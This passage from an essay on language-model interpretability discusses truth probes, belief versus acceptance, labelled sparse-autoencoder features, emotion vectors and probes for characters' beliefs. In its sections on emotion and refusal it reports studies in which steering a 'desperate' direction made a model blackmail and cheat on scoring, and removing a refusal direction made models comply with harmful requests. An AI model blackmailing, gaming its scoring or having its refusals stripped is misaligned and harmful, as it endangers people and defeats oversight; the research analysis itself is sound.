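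A probe that gave 0.2 to "yes" and 0.9 to "no" would also get 0.05, so the method can't determine which end of the direction corresponds to truth. It also can't distinguish truth from other properties that behave the same way under negation. Herrmann and Levinstein give the examples of being true in some other possible world and being what most Westerners believe. They report that this method was also fragile when they rephrased sentences with negations.

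Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) looked for structure that would survive such changes. They used a simple probe whose direction runs from the average activations for false statements to the average for true ones. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Marks and Tegmark concluded that sufficiently large models represent truth and falsehood in a clear linear way. But they also found that the direction seemed to differ between some closely related sets of statements, such as positive and negated statements about cities.

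Friedman and Duede describe an explanation from Lennart Bürger and colleagues, in which a model has two truth directions. One separates true statements from false ones generally, while the other depends on whether the statement is positive or negated. A toy example shows how this could mislead a probe. Suppose that truth adds 1 to the first activation and falsehood subtracts 1. The second activation changes the same way for positive statements but the opposite way for negated ones.

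| Statement | Activations | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is the capital of France (true) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Rome is the capital of France (false) | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Rome is not the capital of France (true) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not the capital of France (false) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

Training a probe on positive statements alone would yield the direction (1, 1), because both activations help separate true statements from false ones. This direction separates them perfectly, but it gives every negated statement a score of 0, so the probe does no better than chance on those. This resembles the drop that Herrmann and Levinstein describe. Training on all four kinds of statement would yield (1, 0), which works for both positive and negated statements.

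*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) reviews studies from 2025 and 2026 in which truth directions changed with factors other than negation, namely the layer, the type and difficulty of the task, and the instructions. Waïss Azizian and colleagues argued that the directions for different tasks are orthogonal (at right angles). If so, a probe for one task would not help with another. Zhuofan Ying and colleagues placed truth directions on a continuum from broadly shared to domain-specific.

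If these probes read beliefs, we should expect some sensitivity to context. If a text says that Ben has moved the key to the drawer, a model that believed the key was in the chest should update that belief. Sensitivity to instructions is more worrying, since telling someone to lie doesn't normally change what they believe. The propositional probes described earlier kept working under such an instruction, though.

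### Truth or common opinion?

Researchers can train a truth probe only on statements whose truth they know. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this excludes claims about free will or string theory and leaves well-settled facts. But most well-settled facts are also widely believed and easy to look up, so a probe could score well by tracking any of these properties instead of truth.

Suppose researchers have 1,000 statements, half of them true, and that truth and common opinion agree on 900. One probe reads common opinion perfectly. Another reads truth but makes random mistakes 10 per cent of the time. Both score 90 per cent overall, but they differ when the researchers cross the two labels:

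| Kind of statement | Number | Opinion probe: correct | Noisy truth probe: correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and widely believed | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| True but widely disbelieved | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| False but widely believed | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| False and widely disbelieved | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

On the 100 statements where truth and opinion disagree, the opinion probe is always wrong, while the noisy truth probe is right 90 per cent of the time. A larger random sample wouldn't distinguish the probes unless the researchers looked at these cases separately. With 10,000 statements in the same proportions, both probes would still score 90 per cent overall.

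The opinion probe could still be reading the model's beliefs, because a model that learned from human writing could share people's common errors. If it did, a perfect probe for its beliefs would also get all 100 statements wrong, since the beliefs it reported would be false. To distinguish the model's beliefs from popular opinion, the researchers would need statements on which the two disagree, and finding those requires independent evidence of what the model believes.

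### Truth or the model's own judgement?

Lu obtained such a sign by asking models about their own answers. Four models with 7 to 14 billion weights answered maths questions and questions about which actor played a part. Lu then asked them in a separate prompt, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" For example, a model might wrongly answer that 14 × 14 is 197 and then endorse that answer by giving "yes" a probability of 0.86.

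Lu sampled eight answers to each question and, when these included both right and wrong answers, chose one of each. Lu then discarded pairs in which either judgement was uncertain, which left four kinds of answer: correct and endorsed, correct but rejected, wrong but endorsed, and wrong and rejected. Lu took the activations at the end of the answer, before the prompt that asked for a judgement.

A probe that reads correctness should give higher scores to correct answers that the model rejects than to wrong answers that it endorses. Lu built probes from the difference between the average activations for correct and wrong answers, without using the model's judgements. Lu built each probe on one subject, maths or films, and tested it on the other, using four models. In all eight tests, the wrong but endorsed answers tended to score higher. In a random pair with one answer of each kind, the endorsed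 answer would have the higher score between 57 and 87 per cent of the time, depending on the test.

Lu then separated two directions, one associated with correctness and one with the model's judgement. When tested on the other subject, the judgement direction ranked the conflicting answers in the expected order 57 to 93 per cent of the time. The correctness direction did so 17 to 44 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The same contrast appeared in tests on two standard sets of multiple-choice questions.

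The activations could still carry information about correctness despite the low figures. Suppose that being correct moves them by (1, 0) and being endorsed moves them by (2, 2), with the opposite moves for wrong and rejected answers. A correct but rejected answer is then at (1, 0) − (2, 2) = (−1, −2), and a wrong but endorsed one is at (−1, 0) + (2, 2) = (1, 2). Going by the first number, the wrong answer looks more correct. Yet a probe along (1, −1) would score the correct answer 1 and the wrong one −1. Lu acknowledges that the study doesn't assess nonlinear probes or probes adapted to a task.

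These results are discouraging for detecting falsehoods but more encouraging for reading beliefs, because a belief probe should follow what the model takes to be true even when the model is wrong. But the "yes" might reflect something other than belief, such as how familiar the answer seems or a tendency to stand by it. Lu mentions these possibilities and says that the experiment can't distinguish endorsement from monitoring for correctness. The experiment also covers only questions on which a model gave both right and wrong answers, and Lu didn't edit the activations to test whether the models use the directions.

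### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that researchers look for a mechanism that internally tags sentences as true or false, perhaps with a level of confidence, and helps determine the model's output. Such a tag would be an attitude marker. They give four standards for calling a representation belief-like, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

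The first is *accuracy*. On questions where the model should have true beliefs, the representation should mostly be right. Otherwise, true beliefs can't explain why the model does so well. Researchers start with easy questions, just as someone learning a stranger's language starts with sentences about whether it is raining. Once they have a reliable method, they can use it to look for false beliefs.

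*Coherence* requires the representation to be consistent across related sentences. If the model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. The method should also work for "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and give the same result when the two claims are in reverse order. Burns and colleagues relied on this standard, but many properties besides belief also meet it.

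*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the representation works for cities, numbers and people. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a practical requirement and see the differences that Marks and Tegmark found as weak evidence against uniformity. They allow that a model could track truth piecemeal and would then have beliefs in some sense. Better methods might also find a pattern in what now looks like a collection of unrelated directions.

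The last standard is *use*, which requires the representation to guide the output as a belief would. In their example, a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. Researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper, that is evidence of use. Use is harder to test here than in Othello, because the effect of a belief depends on the system's goals. A model with the goal of informing people and one with the goal of deceiving them would both benefit from true beliefs, but they would produce different text.

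A model could meet all four standards without having the concept of belief, because none of them requires it to represent anyone as believing anything. The first two standards draw partly on Davidson, who thought that an interpreter has to treat people as mostly right and mostly consistent. Davidson also claimed that believers need the concept of belief, but Herrmann and Levinstein leave that claim out.

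A Davidsonian could answer that leaving a requirement off a list doesn't refute it. Herrmann and Levinstein also speak of "belief-like" representations, and are mainly interested in whether calling them beliefs is useful. These points are fair, but the Davidsonian would then have to say what a model that met all four standards lacked, and why that should count against its having beliefs.

### Believing and accepting

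The standards may be too weak for another reason. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes can't distinguish believing a claim from merely accepting it. They take the distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that someone accepts a claim when she treats it as good enough to act on, whether or not she believes it. Suppose Ana thinks her key is probably in the chest. Before a long trip, she might act as if it were lost and have a new one cut, because being locked out would be a disaster. If she were only going to the shop, she wouldn't bother. What she accepts depends on the stakes, but her belief about the key is the same in both cases.

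A language model might likewise accept everything it relies on and believe none of it. Friedman and Duede point out that acceptances can affect predictions, occur in many domains and be fairly coherent, so a representation of something accepted could do well on the standards for belief. Some of what a model represents is probably accepted but not believed. If a user asks a model to assume that the key is in the chest, the model will answer accordingly, and a probe might give that claim a high score.

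According to Friedman and Duede, beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances vary with practical stakes. Researchers could again cross two labels, writing texts that give strong or weak evidence that the key is in the chest and that make being wrong either trivial or disastrous. If a probe's reading changed with the evidence but not with the stakes, it would behave like a belief. If the same evidence gave a lower reading when more was at stake, it would look more like an acceptance.

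Friedman and Duede think that designing such a dataset would be a research task in itself. They also mention that some philosophers think people's beliefs are fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different ones. If so, a reading that varied with context might indicate a fragmented belief rather than an acceptance. They propose studying how models behave across many settings and combining this with methods for looking inside them.

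The objection is convincing against probes trained only on lists of true and false sentences, which don't vary the stakes. It is less convincing against probes in general, because researchers can measure a probe's output, among other things, as they vary the setting. Researchers do need to be able to tell belief and acceptance apart, but a model could believe some contents and accept others without having the concept of either attitude, because it only has to treat the contents differently.

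### What does a truth direction represent?

Suppose that researchers find a direction that meets all four standards, and that a model's activations score high on it for the sentence "The key is in the chest". There are at least three things this might represent:

- The sentence "The key is in the chest" is true.
- The key is in the chest.
- The model believes that the key is in the chest.

On the first interpretation, the direction is about a sentence, which is itself a representation. By Shea's test the direction would be a meta-representation, because whether it is correct depends on the content of the sentence. But a sentence isn't an attitude, so a model could sort sentences into true and false without representing that people, or the model itself, believe them.

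On the second interpretation, the model represents where the key is, and the high score works like a permission bit, marking that content as something to rely on. The first two interpretations are also more similar than they look. "It is true that the key is in the chest" is correct in exactly the same circumstances as "the key is in the chest", and some philosophers think the longer sentence adds almost nothing.

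Only the third interpretation involves an attitude, so only it would suggest that the model has a concept of belief. A probe's accuracy can't show which interpretation is correct. If the model is usually right about both the key and its own beliefs, all three will usually coincide.

Editing the direction could help decide between the three interpretations, but the tests so far haven't settled the question. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true or false, changed its activations along the supposed truth direction, and checked whether the answer changed. An edit could change that answer under any of the three interpretations.

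A better experiment would compare the model's answers to several questions after the same edit. Researchers could push the direction towards falsehood for "The key is in the chest", then ask the model whether the sentence is true, where someone should look for the key, and what it believes about the key's location. If only the first answer changed, the direction would seem to be about the sentence. If the model started sending people to the drawer, the direction would be functioning as a belief marker, even if the other two answers changed as well. If the model denied believing that the key was in the chest but kept sending people there, the direction would be more like the backup program's list of read-only files, which can be out of date.

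## What do features labelled with attitude words represent?

Researchers sometimes label a unit inside a network with a word for an attitude, such as "fear" or "desire". The unit could represent several things other than what the model fears or wants.

Researchers usually find these units with sparse autoencoders, the networks described earlier that rebuild a model's activations from a few active units. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. An autoencoder of this kind computes the activity of each unit from the model's activations x:

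f = ReLU(w·x + b)

Here w and b are numbers that the autoencoder learns for that unit, and ReLU replaces negative results with 0, so most units are off. Each unit also has a direction in the model's activation space. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its unit's activity and adds the results (plus a fixed offset) to get x̂, its reconstruction of x. Training makes this quantity small on average:

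‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + ...)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the units' total activity, weighted by λ. Suppose x is (3, 4) and three units have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two units can rebuild x exactly with activities of 3 and 4, for a total of 7. The third can do it alone with an activity of 5, so its penalty is smaller. If (3, 4) comes up often, perhaps because the model computes it whenever someone in a text is in danger, training therefore favours giving it its own unit, even though the formula has no term for danger, fear or any other human category.

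In the largest of the three autoencoders, about 65 per cent of the units were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Each autoencoder accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the model's activations. The remaining variation could include information about attitudes that no unit carries.

### How a unit gets its name

Researchers usually use language models to name units because there are millions of them. In a procedure from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one model reads up to ten of the texts that activate a unit most, plus five from each quarter of its range of activity, and describes them in one sentence. A second model then tests the description on up to 50 other texts that activate the unit and 50 random texts that don't. A harder test uses texts that activate a similar unit but not this one.

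Each text consists of one token and at most 32 tokens before it. A reader can see from this that somebody is afraid of a dog, but often not whether the passage comes from a novel, a news report or a chatbot's reply. We therefore can't learn much about whose fear is involved from a label based on such short passages. The random texts also make the test easier, because a unit that tracks danger could do well under the label "fear" if few random texts involve danger or fear.

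A good score for a label doesn't show that the unit responds to everything the label covers. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes eight units whose labels scored over 0.9 but which didn't respond to any of the new texts a model had written to activate them. Three of them may have failed to respond because the new texts began too abruptly. Some other units had low-scoring labels but responded reliably to new texts, and a human reader could usually make sense of these units.

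Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, point out that there are no known correct labels to check against, and that language models both write the labels and grade them. Agreement between several models may only reflect a shared bias. Kim and colleagues built a tool that helps people find the source of a bad label. Sometimes the label leaves out something the texts share, such as their tone. Sometimes the autoencoder has divided one concept between two units for no clear reason, which rewriting the label wouldn't fix. For example, a "fear" unit might not activate for spiders because another unit does.

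It can also be unclear what activates a unit. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that the part of an image where a unit is active often differs from the parts that make it active. One unit that might have seemed to detect an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose to become active. Language models also combine information from different parts of a text, so a unit active at the word "trembling" may depend on a threat several sentences earlier.

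Templeton and colleagues try to show that the concept in a feature's label is reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature's activity changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. For four features, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations per feature fitted the label, and the strongest activations fitted very well. But they caution against reading too much into features for lying, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying differ.

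### Four hypotheses about a "fear" unit

A unit labelled "fear" might track a word, or a topic such as horror films or phobias. It might correspond to the concept of fear, which the model could use in thoughts about anyone. It might be part of how the model attributes fear to someone, such as a character, the user or the assistant it writes as. Or it might be a state of the model itself that does what fear does in animals and people.

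Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern of activity. The last row of this table assumes that the risk of destroying something important is enough to trigger the model's own fear, if it has any.

| Situation | Word or topic | Concept | Attribution | The model's own state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model reads "'Fear' has four letters." | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| It reads "Ben backed away from the growling dog." | Weak | Active | Active | Inactive |
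| It reads "Ben isn't afraid of the dog." | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| It is about to erase a user's only backup, and nobody has mentioned fear. | Inactive | Inactive, unless it thinks about fear | Inactive, unless it takes someone to be afraid | Active |

If a unit labelled "desire" tracks the word, it should be active for the title *A Streetcar Named Desire*. If it plays the role of desire, it should be active while the model is working towards a goal, even if nobody has mentioned wanting anything.

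The hypotheses also predict different effects of steering. Amplifying a unit for the topic of fear should produce more words connected with fear, whatever the model is writing about. If the unit is for the concept, the model should also use fear in its explanations where it otherwise wouldn't, for instance to explain why a character left a party early. If the unit is used to attribute fear, the model should describe someone as afraid and predict that they will run away. If the unit is the model's own fear, amplifying it should make the model more cautious, even in a task with no emotional language, such as choosing which of two files to delete.

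In practice, these predictions overlap. Suppose researchers amplify the unit while a chatbot is answering a question, and it writes, "I'm frightened of what might happen." The topic hypothesis predicts words like these. A model that is thinking about fear is also more likely to write them, and so is a model that represents its assistant character as frightened, because a frightened character would say such things. A model that is itself frightened might write them to report its fear.

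Actions are better evidence than words, but a model that attributes fear to the assistant may also make the assistant act afraid. If the assistant refuses to delete the file, its refusal fits both the third and fourth hypotheses. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know whether the unit also responds to other people's fear, and whether its effects depend on which character the model is playing.

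### Sycophancy, refusal and personas

Templeton and colleagues found several units related to sycophancy. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Willison's blog post about their paper, quotes a list of three: one for empathy or "yeah, me too", one for sycophantic praise and one for sarcastic praise. A flatterer and a sarcastic critic can both write "What a brilliant idea!", so a model that reliably distinguishes them must be using more than those words. But it could do so without being sycophantic itself.

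A model could also flatter people without having the concept of sycophancy, as the earlier example from Chalmers showed. He thinks sycophancy looks more like a character trait than a concept. A unit that is active whenever the model flatters people might therefore be part of what makes it flatter them, just as something in a friendly dog's brain makes it friendly. Chalmers allows that the model might instead have the explicit goal of being sycophantic, which would involve the concept, but he says the results don't make this clear. One test would be whether amplifying the unit also makes the model more inclined to see flattery in what other people write. If amplification only makes the model flatter people more, there is little reason to call the unit a concept.

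Refusal raises a similar problem. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) lists it among the abstract properties for which researchers have found directions they can manipulate. In the study it cites, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared the average activations of 13 chat models on harmful and harmless requests. Removing the direction between the two averages made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

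This is strong evidence that the direction helps to produce refusals. But adding it could make the model believe that a harmless request is harmful, which would be more like changing a belief. Or it could make the model refuse regardless of what it believes about the request, which would be more like giving it an intention. Researchers could test which is happening by asking the steered model how dangerous the request is. Neither result would show that the model has the concept of refusing, since a smoke detector's circuit can set off an alarm without representing alarms.

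Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, and called these directions persona vectors. They told a model to display a trait, such as sycophancy, then told it to avoid the trait, and compared its average activations in the two cases. Steering along the resulting direction made the model display the trait more strongly. The model had to understand the description of the trait to follow the instructions, so it probably has some concept of the trait. But the direction might represent that concept, the fact that the assistant is a flatterer, or a tendency to flatter.

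Unlike belief and fear, sycophancy also isn't an attitude toward a proposition. Ana can fear *that the key is in the river*, but she can't be sycophantic *that* it is.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

The most detailed study of emotion directions is *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), by Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion or using a direct synonym. They then recorded the model's activations on these stories. To get the vector for "desperate", for example, they averaged the activations for the stories about desperation and subtracted the average for the other emotions' stories. They also removed patterns common in neutral dialogues.

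*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) summarises the main results. The 171 vectors differed most along a direction that correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how positive or negative each emotion is. When Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model messages of the form "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain", its activations moved steadily along this direction as the dose increased from safe to dangerous.

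Steering changed the model's behaviour. Amplifying the "desperate" vector made it more likely to blackmail someone who stood in its way and to cheat by exploiting flaws in how a task was scored. Amplifying "loving" made it more sycophantic. But amplifying either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, so amplifying a negative emotion doesn't always make the model behave worse.

Avoiding emotion names doesn't rule out the first hypothesis. A story about a man who is facing arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife contains many words people use when writing about desperation. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much a probe could detect from such words. He used static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers wherever it appears, based on the words it tends to appear with. He averaged the vectors for all the words in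 each story, which discards their order, and looked for emotion directions as Sofroniew and colleagues had.

The original stories weren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model wrote under the same instructions. On topics he held out, the averaged vectors gave the right emotion 41 to 51 per cent of the time, depending on the set of word vectors, compared with 8.3 per cent for a random guess. The vector for the emotion's name alone, with no stories used to find a direction, was right 28 to 33 per cent of the time. In a separate set of comments written by people, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym made almost no difference.

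So a probe that recognises emotions in unseen stories may only be tracking vocabulary, even if the stories never name the emotions. Barenholtz doesn't claim that vocabulary explains every result. In the Tylenol messages, the wording stays almost the same while the danger increases, and averaged word vectors can't be expected to capture that increase. He also says that his comparison can't address the effects of steering.

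Those effects fit the third hypothesis well. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate directions for the current speaker's emotions and the other participant's, but no special set for the assistant. The model uses the same representations for the user's fear during the user's turn, the assistant's fear during the assistant's turn, and the fear of characters in stories. If "desperate" represents the current speaker's desperation, then amplifying it during the assistant's turn would lead the model to write as though the assistant were desperate, and desperate people in stories sometimes resort to blackmail.

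The emotion vectors also don't have contents of their own. If the "afraid" vector is active while the model reads about an overdose, we can't tell from that whether the model represents fear that the user will die, fear that the user will be angry, or fear of nothing in particular. Researchers would have to show that something binds the emotion to a content, as the tags described earlier bind Alice to Laos. Otherwise the vector might work more like a mood.

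### Functional pleasure and displeasure

Some researchers claim that models have states that work like pleasure and displeasure. Valence is the philosophical term for how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, whether that state is a headache or amusement at a joke. Williams assesses the evidence for *functional* valence, meaning states that play the causal role of pleasant and unpleasant states, whether or not the system consciously feels anything. He considers the emotion study and two others.

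Richard Ren and colleagues (2026) showed 56 models pairs of transcripts, formatted as though the model had taken part in the conversations, and asked each model which conversation had made it happier or less sad. The choices were coherent enough for the researchers to give each conversation an average value and a standard deviation. If conversations A and B have averages of 1 and 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, this method predicts that the model will choose A about 92 per cent of the time. In twelve of the models, a probe on the activations predicted choices with 82.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.6 per cent for values calculated from the choices themselves.

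Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to navigate a maze made of emojis. One emoji brought a reward and another a penalty, and neither had an obvious positive or negative meaning. Rewarded and penalised endings shifted the model's activations in nearly opposite directions, which the researchers call Gold and Mold. The activations also moved towards Gold when the model succeeded at unrelated tasks, such as maths questions. Steering towards Mold made the model less confident, more likely to refuse requests and more likely to interrupt its own reasoning with "Wait — no, that's not right." The same steering worked on versions of the model that had never seen the maze, so the researchers think training used a direction that was already there. They interpret this direction as an estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals.

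Williams agrees that all three studies found internal states that can be positive or negative, vary in strength and change with the situation in a fairly regular way. But he thinks many other states would also meet these conditions:

| What the state might be | Why it isn't pleasure or displeasure |
| --- | --- |
| A desire or preference | Someone can be motivated to reach a goal by a state that isn't pleasant or unpleasant. |
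| A belief about value | Someone can believe that gold is valuable without enjoying it. |
| A belief about someone's feelings | Thinking that a friend is upset is different from being upset, and people can be wrong even about their own past feelings. |
| A belief about success | Someone can know that they got what they wanted and feel little pleasure. |
| Role-play | An actor can keep track of a character's pain without being in pain. |
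| Something unfamiliar | The state's causes and effects might not match any human category. |

Several of these would be states of the model itself, as the fourth hypothesis says, but mislabelled. If the Gold direction plays the role of a belief about success, "pleasure" would be the wrong name for it, even though it is a state of the model and affects what the model does.

To rule out the alternatives, Williams looks for more distinctive features of valence. Pleasure motivates people to get more of something, and displeasure motivates them to get less. Ren and colleagues came closest to testing this, by telling models that they could call a function to end a conversation. Models tended to use it more in conversations the researchers assigned a lower value, although this connection was much weaker in some models than in others. Williams points out that a model might have learned which topics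 are inappropriate, and might both end those conversations and call them unhappy for that reason. Ren and colleagues didn't steer along the direction their probe found, so they didn't show that this direction causes models to end conversations.

People also act on their feelings directly, as when someone takes a painkiller without treating the injury. None of the three studies tested for this.

Many theorists think valence helps animals compare very different options, such as resting and looking for food. The values that Ren and colleagues calculated summarise a model's choices but may not describe what produces them. Oscar Gilg and colleagues (2026) found better evidence, a direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task. Steering along it could make Gemma-3-27B choose tasks it would otherwise have rejected. But removing the direction hardly changed the model's ordinary choices, and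 steering had no effect in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. Williams considers the study the best evidence so far that a model compares options on a common scale. He adds that people also have value signals that seem unrelated to pleasure, such as those that guide attention.

A person's pain is their own in a way that their belief about someone else's pain isn't. The emotion vectors apply equally to the assistant, the user and fictional characters, so they don't seem to be the assistant's own in this way. This isn't conclusive, because humans probably use some of the same mechanisms for their own emotions and other people's, and something else in the model might treat the assistant's emotions differently.

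Finally, moods affect how people and animals think. Someone in a bad mood is more likely to remember bad events and to expect the worst from an ambiguous situation. None of the three studies tested for these effects in language models. Williams concludes that the studies haven't established functional valence, but he thinks it's still possible that models have it.

His proposed experiments would help distinguish attributing a feeling from having something that plays its role. In one experiment, a model chooses between three buttons. The first steers its activations in the supposedly pleasant direction, the second steers them in the unpleasant direction, and the third does nothing. If the states motivate the model as pleasure and displeasure would, it should come to prefer the first button, especially when it starts from an unpleasant state. The model would write nothing between choices, so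 it couldn't infer its state from its own words.

Another experiment would steer a model in the maze after each move, instead of rewarding it, and check whether it kept heading for the right emojis after the steering stopped. Williams also suggests steering a model towards different interpretations of ambiguous material by changing its apparent mood, although a model playing a gloomy character might be pessimistic too. So he would also test whether its supposed pleasures change with its character. For example, a philosopher might enjoy an abstract debate more than an estate agent would. If steering the model towards each character changes the supposed pleasure in this way, that supports the role-play interpretation.

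### Is causal role enough?

Sofroniew and colleagues say their results show that the model represents emotion concepts, but not that it feels emotions as people do. They add that this distinction may not matter for understanding its behaviour, and they find the term "functional emotions" useful. This is reasonable, because a model that commits blackmail because it represents the assistant as desperate is no less dangerous than one that does so because it is desperate itself. Chalmers similarly suggests that researchers could use broader notions of attitudes that don't require a mind, because these would still help to predict what a system does.

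One could extend the functional accounts of belief and desire to every mental state, so that fear, for example, would be nothing more than its causal role. If a model's state had all the typical causes and effects of fear, it would be arbitrary to refuse to call it fear just because the model also uses it to understand fictional characters.

However, this argument requires a feature to play the *right* role, which is much harder than having some effect on behaviour. Zare makes this point about the emotion vectors. She thinks they show a "limited but genuine" kind of emotional organisation, but that steering supports only a weak, "role-neutral" claim that the model uses them. Fear usually changes attention, memory, how someone judges a situation and what they are ready to do, and nobody has shown that an emotion vector does all of this in a coordinated way. Williams similarly objects that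 researchers have tested only part of the causal role, though he doesn't deny that this role is what matters for functional valence.

The role-play interpretation is harder to assess. Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin (2026) argue that if there are mental states here, they belong to the persona and not to the underlying model. The assistant's fear could then be real even though it disappears when the model changes character. Williams is inclined to disagree because a model's persona seems to depend on explicit representations in a fairly small part of its activation space, which makes the persona more like a part an actor keeps in mind than an ordinary human personality, but he says this is far from a proof.

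The difference matters in practice. If a model is desperate only when it plays a desperate character, changing the character should help, but it might not if the model has a desperation of its own that persists across characters.

### Having the attitude and having the concept

A unit labelled "fear" may represent the concept of fear without the model being afraid. Suppose a company monitors its chatbot for a unit labelled "intent to deceive", and the unit becomes active while the chatbot is summarising a spy novel. The unit may only be tracking which characters are lying to whom. Concepts and attitudes are particularly easy to confuse in language models, because these models learn from text full of descriptions of people's attitudes. Concepts of attitudes help a model predict such text, even if it has few attitudes itself.

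Finding a state that works like an attitude also doesn't show that the model has the concept of that attitude. The directions from the maze experiment affect how a model reasons and whether it refuses requests, and they may work like a judgement that things are going badly. But the researchers found them by comparing rewarded and penalised moves, which doesn't show that the model represents anyone as judging anything. Qwen3-4B has probably also learned something about judgements from its training text, but evidence for that would have to come from elsewhere, such as a test of whether it can tell that Ben thinks things are going badly when they aren't.

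These two possibilities affect Davidson's claim differently. If a model uses the "afraid" vector to attribute fear to people, the vector is evidence that the model has at least a simple concept of fear, but it doesn't show that the model is afraid. If the vector plays the role of fear in the model, it is evidence of an attitude, at least once researchers find what the fear is about. Only a model that has the attitude without the concept would be a counterexample to the idea that each attitude requires its own concept, and none of these studies was designed to find one.

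## Do language models represent other people's beliefs as beliefs?

If the five-step argument is right and language models have beliefs, they should also be able to represent what Ana or Ben believes. Researchers have found internal states that seem to do this. It is less clear whether these states represent a belief *as* a belief or are only a second description of the world linked to a character.

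### Reading a character's belief

Noor works in a coffee shop and fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker replaces it with almond milk. In one version of the story Noor sees this, and in the other she doesn't. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave such stories to the model Mistral-7B-Instruct, each followed by a statement about the milk. They labelled every statement twice:

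| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True according to Noor | True in fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk. | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk. | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk. | No | Yes |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk. | Yes | No |

They trained separate linear probes for the two labels on each of the model's attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier words to later ones. For the facts, the probe on the best head was right 97.8 per cent of the time. For the character's perspective, the probes on most heads did no better than guessing (50 per cent), and the best was right 78.3 per cent of the time. A probe that confused Noor's belief with the facts would always be right when she saw the swap and always wrong when she didn't. The best probe was right 80.7 per cent of the time when she saw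 it and 76.2 per cent when she didn't, so it wasn't confusing the two.

A linear probe also couldn't have computed Noor's belief from separate records of the milk and of what she saw. Suppose one activation, m, is 1 if the statement mentions almond milk and −1 if it mentions oat milk, and another, s, is 1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she didn't. The statement is true according to Noor when m and s are equal. A probe that computes a·m + b·s outputs a + b and −(a + b) in the two cases where m and s are equal, and a − b and −(a − b) in the two where they differ. Each pair of outputs averages zero, so no cut-off can have one pair entirely above it and the other entirely below it. The model must therefore already have combined the two pieces of information, at least partly.

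Zhu and colleagues then steered the model along the direction for "true according to the character but false in fact", and asked it what the characters believed. They did the same with a second model, DeepSeek-7B:

| Correct answers | Mistral, before → after | DeepSeek, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Character sees the change | 95% → 85% | 73% → 63% |
| Character doesn't see it | 33% → 66% | 47% → 74% |
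| Both versions of the same story | 31% → 58% | 37% → 38% |

Steering in random directions barely affected Mistral, so the improvement in its last row is evidence that the direction helps it separate the two perspectives. DeepSeek's last row hardly changed, and steering seems mostly to have pushed that model towards whichever answer contradicted the facts, whether or not the character had seen them.

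Part of Mistral's gain also came from how it formatted its answers. In at least 3 of the 33 stories that steering corrected, Mistral had originally given the right belief next to the wrong letter. However, steering with the same direction also raised accuracy on false beliefs from 63.8 to 71.0 per cent in stories written to a different template, and it barely changed scores on a general knowledge test.

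In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) later probed models of different sizes and found that their representations of belief were structured, but that changes to the prompt disrupted them. If models really track what Noor believes, irrelevant changes in wording shouldn't affect these representations much, though many probes for truth are also sensitive to wording.

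*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that process video. In the short films it used, two figures move between three rooms, and a closed door stops a figure from seeing what happens behind it. In two models, probes found heads that distinguished correct from incorrect combinations of a perspective and a belief, and steering along the directions the probes found improved the models' answers. But the researchers grouped errors of perspective with errors about belief, so a head could help the probe by detecting a mismatch between a video and a text.

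### Looking back to find what Carla believes

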